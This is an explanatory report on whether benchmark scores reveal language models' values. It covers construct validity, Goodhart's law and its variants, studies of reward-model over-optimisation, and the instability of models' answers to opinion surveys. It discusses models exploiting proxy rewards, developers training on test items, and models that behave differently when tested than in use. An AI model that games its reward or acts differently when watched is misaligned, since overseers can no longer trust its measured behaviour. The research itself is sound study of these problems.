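# Do benchmark scores show what a language model values? Goodhart's law and the validity of model tests

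## What do "benchmark score", "value" and "Goodhart's law" mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. This report is about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text and then produce text in reply to a prompt. Most benchmarks test skills such as mathematics or programming. Others ask a model to settle a moral dilemma, rate how important it is to help others, or pick the better of two outcomes. Researchers, companies and newspapers often read the resulting scores as evidence of what the model values.

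A benchmark score sometimes shows what a language model values, but not always. A questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people may never have measured a language model's values. A test that did measure them may stop doing so once developers train their models to score well on it, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

### From construct to claim

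Nobody can observe honesty or planning ability directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a property a construct and defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To make a claim about a construct, a tester must first choose tasks on which it should affect performance, set a rule for turning responses into numbers, and combine the numbers into a score. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing of interest.

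Suppose a survey item reads "How important is it to this person to help others?", where "this person" is the respondent, who answers on a scale from 1 to 6. This simplifies an item from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues designed for people. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the original as "It's very important to him to help the people around him", and counts it towards benevolence, one of the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. The phrase "this person" comes from related questions in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll; *EAVIT* (2025) reproduces those questions. In the revised questionnaire that *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) used, the respondent reads a short description of somebody and rates how similar they are to that person, from 1 for "Not like me at all" to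 6 for "Very much like me". The questionnaire doesn't specify what it would mean for a language model to be like the person described.

Now take a planning problem. There are three blocks. Block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. A legal move takes one block that has nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another clear block. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. (The shortest answer: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.)

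| Step | Survey item | Planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Benevolence | Planning ability |
| Task | Rate the importance of helping others | Write a list of moves that builds the tower |
| Scoring rule | Average the answer with those to the other benevolence items | Run the moves in a simulator: 1 if every move is legal and the tower stands at the end, otherwise 0 |
| Score (invented) | 5.5 out of 6 | 80 of 100 such problems solved |
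| Claim | "The model values helping people" | "The model can plan" |

The same answers can get different scores under different scoring rules. If a model builds the tower in five moves instead of three, it scores 1 in the simulator but 0 under a rule that compares its answer with a stored three-move solution. Similarly, suppose a model answers 5 to every item on the questionnaire. On a plain average, it scores 5 for benevolence, which suggests a generous character, but it also scores 5 for wanting power and for wanting a good time. If the tester subtracts the model's average over all items, its benevolence score is 0.

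The two columns also differ in a way that no choice of scoring rule removes. The simulator checks a plan against the rules of the blocks, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model says the plan works. The questionnaire has no such check, so if a model answers 6, nothing else in the test can show whether the 6 is accurate.

Most problems arise in the last step, from score to claim. "The model solved 80 of 100 three-block problems" hardly goes beyond the score, but "The model can plan" also covers tasks such as planning delivery routes and weddings. The broader claim needs evidence from a similarly broad range of tasks.

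### The kinds of test

Researchers in this field mainly use four kinds of test. One is the questionnaire, which asks for ratings of statements, usually in the abstract. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used the forty-item Portrait Values Questionnaire with language models, along with an 85-item questionnaire about how often the respondent does various everyday things. The second questionnaire is still self-report, even though it asks about behaviour, because the respondent states how often it does something and nobody observes whether it does.

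In a forced choice, the model must pick one of two options, such as spending an hour helping a colleague or spending it finishing its own task. A single choice gives little information, but a researcher can use a few thousand of them to rank all the options.

A moral dilemma is a short story in which two considerations conflict, such as a promise to a friend and the safety of a stranger. The model gives a verdict, sometimes with reasons. The scorer may compare the verdict with an answer key or with what most people say, or may grade the reasons.

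A planning problem specifies a starting position, a goal and the permitted moves, as with the blocks.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked in the abstract, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing when they face the options. Questionnaires collect stated preferences. Forced choices and dilemmas come closer to measuring revealed preferences, but with language models the situation is very often only described, so a model may write "I would help the colleague" about a colleague who doesn't exist.

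### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when asked, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words and counts value alignment as a propensity. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), AI evaluation has so far concentrated on capabilities, and measures of propensity have mostly been simple totals of some bias or tendency, with no proper model behind them.

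The two need different mathematics. Test designers often describe a capability with a logistic curve from item response theory, the standard statistical theory of tests. In its simplest form the chance that a respondent of ability θ (theta) solves an item of difficulty b is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and more ability always helps. But too much or too little of a propensity can hurt performance. In a task that involves investing money, for example, a reckless respondent loses it and a timid one never invests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* therefore extends the curve so that each item has a lower and an upper limit, and a respondent does well when its tendency falls between them. The usual capability curve is a special case. The paper tested this on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and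 ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). Systems with similar capabilities differed in performance in ways that their propensities predicted.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to shift a model from −3 to +3 on these scales. If a paragraph of instructions can move a tendency along the scale, then a measured propensity belongs to the model together with its instructions, rather than to the model alone, and a score should be reported with those instructions.

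A claim about values is a claim about propensity, which is a tendency to act in a certain way. Cronbach and Meehl hold that crediting people with an attribute means saying that they "will, in situation X, act in manner Y (with a stated probability)". Saying that a model values helping therefore means, at the least, that it will probably help in situations where it could do otherwise. Knowing what a helpful person would do is a capability. A model can have that knowledge in full and still tend to act differently, just as a novelist can know how a swindler talks without being one.

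A correct plan is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model could produce it, provided that it hadn't memorised the answer. A failed plan is weaker evidence of inability, since the model may have refused the task or stopped too soon, and those are matters of propensity. In the survey example, any model that can follow the instructions can give any answer from 1 to 6, so the inference depends entirely on why it gave that answer and not another, which can't be determined from a single number.

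### Four things that "the model values X" can mean

People who say that a model values helping may have any of these in mind:

1. The model says so. The evidence would be its answers to direct questions, with a check that they survive a change of wording.
2. The model acts so across situations. The evidence would be a record of what it does in many unlike situations, including some where helping has a cost and some that don't look like tests.
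3. Its choices fit a consistent ranking. The evidence would be a large set of choices between pairs, in which a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and in which the ranking predicts choices that the researcher has not yet put to it.
4. Something inside the model causes such choices. The evidence would be an experiment on the network itself: the researcher finds an internal state, strengthens or suppresses it, and sees whether the choices shift as predicted while the rest of the model's behaviour stays much as it was.

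A model can easily have one of these without the others. It may rate helping at 6 and then do only half of a tedious job a user gives it. A program that always picked the option that came first alphabetically would have a perfectly consistent ranking, but we wouldn't call that a value. A model may also help in every situation a tester tries because its system prompt tells it to, in which case the tester has in a sense tried only one situation.

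Of the four senses of "value", action across situations is the closest to the classic account of constructs. Cronbach and Meehl thought constructs were unlikely to be physiological, and they treated identifying them with something in the nervous system as a minor part of the work. So a claim about values doesn't require knowing the mechanism. They also resisted the opposite view, that a construct is nothing more than the scores, and had sympathy for constructs "evidenced by performance but distinct from it". Language models change the practical position somewhat, because researchers can examine their internals in ways they can't examine a person's. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) is an example of this research, and uses the Portrait Values Questionnaire as one of its evaluation datasets. Evidence about a model's internal state still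 has to be linked to evidence about its conduct, or there would be no reason to call that state a value.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when irrelevant details change. *The effect of changing component grade boundaries on the assessment outcome*, an article on school examinations in England, frames this as the question "how would the assessment outcomes change if the assessment were replicated?" The article adds that the answer depends on what the examiner holds constant and what varies. For a language model, the irrelevant details include the exact wording, the order of the options and chance, since models usually choose their words partly at random. One simple check on the survey item is to reverse the scale, so that 1 means "very important". A respondent who gave 6 before should now give 1. If a model gives 6 both times, its answer depended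 more on the digit than on the importance of helping.

A reliable test can still be worthless, of course. A model that answers 6 to everything is as repeatable as anyone could wish.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts behaviour outside the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's procedure, researchers give the test, later obtain an independent measure of what they want to predict (the criterion) on the same subjects, and compute the correlation between the two, a number between −1 and 1. The test need not resemble the criterion. In their example, a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even if the employer doesn't care whether a worker can handle blocks. For the survey item, a researcher could put the question to thirty models, observe over the next month how much work each does for its users, and correlate the answers with the amount of work.

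Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct. According to Cronbach and Meehl, it becomes an issue when no criterion seems fully adequate to define the quality one wants to measure. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That result is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. No single result would settle the question,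 but together they support the anxiety claim because the theory of anxiety predicts the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations.

By this standard, a high score on a benevolence scale is the start of an investigation. The model may value helping, but it may instead give whatever answer looks good, repeat the most common answer in its training text, or lean towards high numbers. Each of these explanations predicts a different result in a further test.

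The same paper's account of the thermometer is also encouraging for test builders. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers only if the readings agreed with touch. But observers with thermometers agreed with one another, the instrument gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and a theory eventually explained why mercury expands. By then, people could trust the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed. A test of model values might likewise come to deserve more trust than users' impressions of a model, but it would first have to agree with those impressions and then gain the same kinds of further support.

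### Goodhart's law and its relatives

So far, this section has discussed what a benchmark score measures when nobody is trying to raise it. Goodhart's law is about what happens when people do try.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they couldn't set directly, so they targeted the quantity of money instead. There are several ways to measure that quantity, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of shocks such as the rise in oil prices. But the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law*, a first-person account that a central-banking blog posted in 2018, that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted.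 He said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

Goodhart intended the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He also argues that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures by the people under them. Popular versions of the law leave this out. A company that publishes its own model's benchmark scores has a motive to manipulate them and a motive to ignore the manipulation.

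Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had reached a similar view of public statistics before Goodhart made his remark. His *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) began as a conference paper in May 1974. Campbell held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He thought that school achievement tests, for example, might well be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose this value and distort the teaching when scores become its goal.

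Campbell's clearest example came from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most people found teaching the answers scandalous, but Campbell noted that they still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. The same debate now goes on about how developers may prepare a model for a benchmark.

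The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from *Improving ratings*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Her example was examination results. Once everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the grade is much less useful for telling them apart.

Her version is the most quotable and the most sweeping. Goodhart said that a regularity will tend to collapse, which allows for measures that hold up under some pressure, so his weaker wording is safer to apply to benchmarks. All three versions apply only to a measure that was once good. If the survey item never had anything to do with a model's conduct, it lacked construct validity from the start, and Goodhart's law doesn't explain its failure.

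There is some reason to expect Goodhart's law to apply more strongly in machine learning than in government. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a model means adjusting it to improve a measured quantity, so the measure is the target by definition. That quantity is not usually a benchmark score, but developers put pressure on the benchmark when they choose training data, methods or the version to release with the score in mind. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) apply Goodhart's original sentence to prediction models whose subjects can alter the data about themselves. The well-known statements of the law are too imprecise to predict how much pressure a measure can take or how far its link with the intended goal will weaken. Formal versions of the law try to work this out.

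## When does a higher score stop meaning more of what it measures?

People use the name "Goodhart's law" for three different failures, and the remedy depends on which of them has occurred.

A score may never have tracked what the test was meant to measure. If every model answers a questionnaire with whichever numbers look best, for example, the test lacked construct validity from the start.

Strictly speaking, Goodhart's law covers only cases where a score tracked what it was meant to measure until someone optimised it. For example, a set of programming problems might once have separated models that were better at programming from those that were worse. If developers then trained models on close copies of the problems, scores would rise faster than skill.

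Or the score may track the construct only under test conditions. A model may be patient in every two-message exchange of a politeness test and short-tempered by the fortieth message of a real conversation. This can happen even if nobody has tried to raise the score. (A model that can tell a test from ordinary use is a special case.)

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, applies Goodhart's law to benchmarks. It argues that once developers train on data that includes the test items, report results selectively or tune a model to please its raters, the score increasingly measures the optimisation itself. The paper relates this to a second argument, that a fixed benchmark is a sample from one fixed distribution of tasks, so a high score can't show how a model will do when the tasks change. A high score indeed can't prove that, but the same would be true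 of a benchmark nobody had tried to beat, so this problem is separate from Goodhart's law.

A single benchmark can also fail in more than one way. In HotpotQA, a system answers a question from Wikipedia passages and marks the sentences that support its answer. Systems are ranked publicly by how closely those sentences match the ones human annotators marked. For *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the output of ten systems from the ranking and five artificial systems with known properties, such as right answers with randomly chosen supporting sentences. The automatic scores correlated poorly with the human ratings, which is a problem of validity. They also became less informative the more often people used them, as Goodhart's law would predict. The researchers call this initial evidence.

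A tester needs an independent measure of the construct to tell the failures apart. If the score disagreed with that measure before anyone optimised for the score, the test was never valid and needs replacing. If the two agreed for early models but not for later ones, optimisation is the likely cause, and the inflated scores should fall on fresh items of the same kind. If the score and the measure agree on fresh items but not in ordinary use, the tester has to make the test more like ordinary use.

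### Four ways in which optimisation weakens a measure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the score is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. If a developer tests twenty versions of a model on one benchmark and releases the one with the highest score, that version is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, so its lead will tend to shrink on new items. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

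In the **extremal** case, optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to what it measures no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of an automatic grader trained only on answers for which longer meant better. A developer who optimises against this grader gets longer and longer answers, but past some length the answers stop improving. The grader may have learned too simple a rule, or the relationship itself may change at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A tester who knows how noisy a score is can correct for luck with Bayes' rule, but extremal effects may change behaviour sharply with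 little warning.

In **causal** Goodhart, the developer raises the score without improving what it is meant to measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, pupils take two tests whose results correlate, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher then trains general test-taking skills, the correlation is likely to fall. A developer could likewise teach a language model to eliminate implausible options in multiple-choice exams, which might raise its scores in medicine and law without teaching it any medicine or law. Training can cause this problem, but choosing among finished models can't, because choosing doesn't change them.

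In **adversarial** cases, someone whose goals differ from the tester's acts on the score. A company whose investors watch a ranking may train its model on the test items, much as the contractors in Texarkana taught the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases that involve incentives "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

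The regressional variant is an awkward fit for Goodhart's law, because a noisy score can remain a useful guide no matter how strongly people select for high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. The regressional effect can be mild, as a small calculation shows.

### What happens to ability as the score rises

Let G (for "goal") be a model's ability, M its measured score, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the error, so that

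M = G + ξ.

Suppose that ability and error are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected ability of a model that scores m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = m / 2.

A score of 2 therefore implies an expected ability of 1, and a score of 4 implies 2. The score is twice the expected ability, so it overstates ability by a known proportion, but a higher score always means a higher expected ability.

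El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied in general how two quantities change as one raises a minimum score and keeps only the models above it. These are the correlation between score and ability among the remaining models, and the mean ability of those models. The two can behave quite differently. In the example with normal distributions, the correlation is 0.71 among all models but only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent. The mean ability of that top 1 per cent is still about 1.9, which would put a typical member well ahead of most models. The score is therefore useful for finding strong models even though it ranks them poorly against each other.

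In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi turned this difference into four cases, according to what happens as the threshold approaches the highest possible score:

| Case | Correlation between score and goal among top scorers | Mean of the goal among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
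| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The example with normal distributions is benign. (Its "maximum" is infinite, since the normal distribution has no upper limit.) The two papers use these terms differently. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang called Goodhart's law "weak" when the correlation among top scorers fades to zero and "strong" when it turns negative, so they count the same example as a very weak case.

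When ability and error are independent, whether a higher score keeps indicating more ability depends mainly on their tails, or how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed power law, the chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks only as a power of x, so very large values occasionally occur. A very high score must come from high ability, a large error or both. If ability has the heavier tail, top scorers mostly have high ability, and there is no Goodhart effect. If error has the heavier tail, top scores mostly reflect luck or some other source of large errors.

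El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several combinations of ability and error distributions. When ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, mean ability rises with the threshold and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. With the same abilities and a power-law error, mean ability first rises and then drops back to the average for all models. The 2024 paper classes this as a strong effect because the correlation among top scorers turns negative. By the 2025 definitions it is only weak, because mean ability doesn't fall to its minimum, even though selection has lost all its benefit.

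An invented example produces the same rise and fall on an ordinary benchmark scale. Of 1,000 models, 990 score exactly their true ability, spread evenly from 40 to 80. Developers have trained the other ten on the test items, and these all score 95, although their mean ability is 60.

| Models selected by score | Mean score | Mean ability |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Top 500 | 71 | 70 |
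| Top 110 | 80 | 76 |
| Top 20 | 87 | 70 |
| Top 10 | 95 | 60 |

A buyer who picks from the top 110 models gets a mean ability of about 76. A buyer who picks from the top ten gets 60, which is no better than picking a model at random. Yet the score looks excellent by the usual check, because the correlation between score and ability across all 1,000 models is about 0.95 if the ten vary in ability as much as the others do.

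A high overall correlation is therefore weak support for trusting the top of a ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the overall correlation is ρ (rho), selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9 that fraction is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious for the invented example. Following it would mean stopping at the top third, although mean ability keeps rising until about the top 100. In one of the paper's own examples, in which ability and error both follow power laws, the harm appears only once selection is as strict as one in four million. The tails determine what happens when selection is strict enough, but that may be stricter than any benchmark user would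 apply.

The assumption that error is independent of ability also matters a great deal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped it and found that, with normal distributions, the effect stayed benign as long as ability varied more than error. They then constructed a case in which ability has a light tail, error has a heavy one, and large errors tend to go with low ability. Here mean ability falls to its minimum, which is the strong case. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the heaviness of that tail no longer determines the outcome by itself. A similar dependence seems plausible for benchmarks, since a developer with a poor model has more reason to train it on the test items.

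Error can also depend on what a system does after its test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already consumed. The test underestimated this drift. Across a wide range of candidate algorithms, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction. Among 100,000 candidates, the highest true satisfaction was 56,539 on the paper's scale, but the candidate with the highest test score had a true satisfaction of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider their model compelling evidence about real systems because it is so simple.

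*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reads the theorems as suggesting that relative tail thickness is the main factor, but notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Benchmark scores also usually have a ceiling, so they can't strictly have a power-law tail. The question that still applies to benchmarks is whether the very highest scores are more likely to come from ability or from error.

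### Over-optimised reward models

Much of the early experimental evidence on how this happens in language models comes from their training. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. This training directly optimises the rating, which is a proxy for what people want.

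Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers got worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against these proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

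They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy rates highest. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model itself so that it tends to write highly rated answers. To express how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and defined the distance d as its square root. The gold score R then followed these curves:

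Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the size of the initial gain, and β sets the size of the loss that overtakes it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress.

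Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it still predicted well when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. Regressional effects with normal noise can't explain a falling gold score, because under those conditions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The researchers mostly attribute the fall to extremal effects, in which the answers drift away from the kind the reward model was trained on. Consistent with this, larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

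Two other results were unexpected. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, though the researchers tested only these two sizes. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. It worked much like stopping training early, but the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

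The gold judge was itself a model, so the experiment measured the gap between proxy and gold but not the gap between the gold model's judgements and what people want. The experiment also did not capture adversarial effects, because Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They advised caution in extrapolating the curves to stronger systems.

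*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that adjust a language model straight from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model whose ratings could be exploited. With judgements by the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length didn't cure the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the training was evidently exploiting more than length.

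Another question was how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

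√(min{log M, K}),

where M is now the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit, so K should grow only in step with log M. To double K safely, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons.

The measured peaks fitted this form very well. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 80.3 per cent for the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. But plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so for that proxy the data rule out fast growth but don't distinguish between the two slow curves. The evidence for the square root of log M was stronger with larger proxies. Under either curve, returns on extra data diminish quickly. If the peak were proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

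Developers can also collect new human judgements during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same from round to round. Retraining reduces the extremal loss but does not address noise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of later research, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

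Theory gives some reason to worry about stronger optimisers. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe an earlier proof that when the reward has a heavy tail, there is always a way for a model to get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a low KL penalty while its true reward stays low. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than one that acts without information about the goal, unless the proxy specifies the goal in astronomical detail. It also proves that an agent of sufficiently limited capability can benefit from a crude proxy, which is consistent with the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

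How far we can trust a proxy therefore depends on how hard somebody has optimised it. In the reward-model experiments, the researchers controlled the amount of optimisation and could plot the gold score against it. Readers of a benchmark ranking usually can't do this, because the developer may not have disclosed how many versions it tried or how closely its training data resembled the test, and there is rarely a gold score to compare with the published one.

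## Do models give stable answers to value questionnaires?

A value questionnaire has no correct score to check against, but a tester can check its reliability by changing the wording or the order of the options. Language models' answers to single questions often change when this is done. Averages over many questions are more stable, although they can hide inconsistent answers to individual questions.

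### How an opinion poll becomes a test

Most of these tests reuse surveys that social scientists wrote for people, because the surveys come with thousands of human answers for comparison. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health, along with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65.

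A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The researchers therefore show the model a question with options A to D, read off the probabilities of the four letters, and rescale them to add up to 1. They compare the result with the share of people who chose each option.

OpinionQA makes this comparison with the 1-Wasserstein distance W, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, if moving all the probability by one option costs 1. With N options, the similarity score is

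1 − W / (N − 1).

Suppose everyone in a group answers "A great deal", the first of four options. A model that always picks the second option, "A fair amount", is at distance 1 and scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last, "Not at all", is at distance 3 and scores 0.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Its similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares probabilities option by option and ignores the order of the scale. In the example above, it would give "A fair amount" and "Not at all" the same score, since nobody in the group chose either.

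Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models and found that, on most topics, the models' opinions differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change differ from each other. Durmus and colleagues tested one model from the AI company Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked it how a Russian would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a 74 per cent probability, but only about 31 per cent of Russians in the survey chose that answer.

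Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately. Durmus and colleagues wrote that the surveys they used have limited construct validity for language models, because the surveys were not designed to test models.

Other tests use a scoring key instead of human answers. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but can't choose a neutral option. The key places them on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis.

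### Changing the order of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey, with the options in many different orders. The letters stayed in alphabetical order while the options moved, so "A" sometimes stood for "male" and sometimes for "female". A model that responded only to content would pick "A" half the time on such a question. All the models were substantially biased towards or against "A", and the smaller ones tended to give the same letter whatever it stood for.

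The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the different orders. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

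Many of these questions concern sex, income or health insurance, none of which a language model has, so an even spread is arguably a sensible reply. The more damaging result is that on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, too, models seemed to agree most with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models best matched moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these are the groups with the most even answers in those polls.

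Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when the answer options were reordered. The two findings are compatible, because a model with evenly spread answers will resemble groups with evenly spread answers whatever the order. The resemblance is then stable but is weak evidence of the model's opinions.

Averaging over option orders is a standard remedy in survey research, but it can hide a model's sensitivity to order. Suppose an item asks how important it is to help others, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). A model answers 4 when the options run from 1 to 5, and 2 when they run from 5 to 1. The average is 3, a neutral answer that the model never gave. It picked the fourth option on the list both times, so it may have responded only to position. A model that answered 3 in both orders would get the same average, so testers should also report the gap between the orders (here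 2 points).

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answer options moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 of the scale's range, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers corrected for this by using each order for half of the answers. Option order also affects people's answers, but usually only modestly.

Averaging a model's answers to different versions of a prompt is defensible when the answers are close together. *The Generation Gap* (2024) found that eight versions of a prompt produced inconsistent answers on 56.3 per cent of World Values Survey questions. Yet on 95.5 per cent of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its immediate neighbours. Averaging a run of 4s with an occasional 3 or 5 does little harm, but the average misleads when the answers fall on opposite sides of the scale.

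### Forced answers and open answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. They gave the test to ten models without such a prompt. Four never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave invalid answers to about a quarter of the propositions. Of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 emphasised that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

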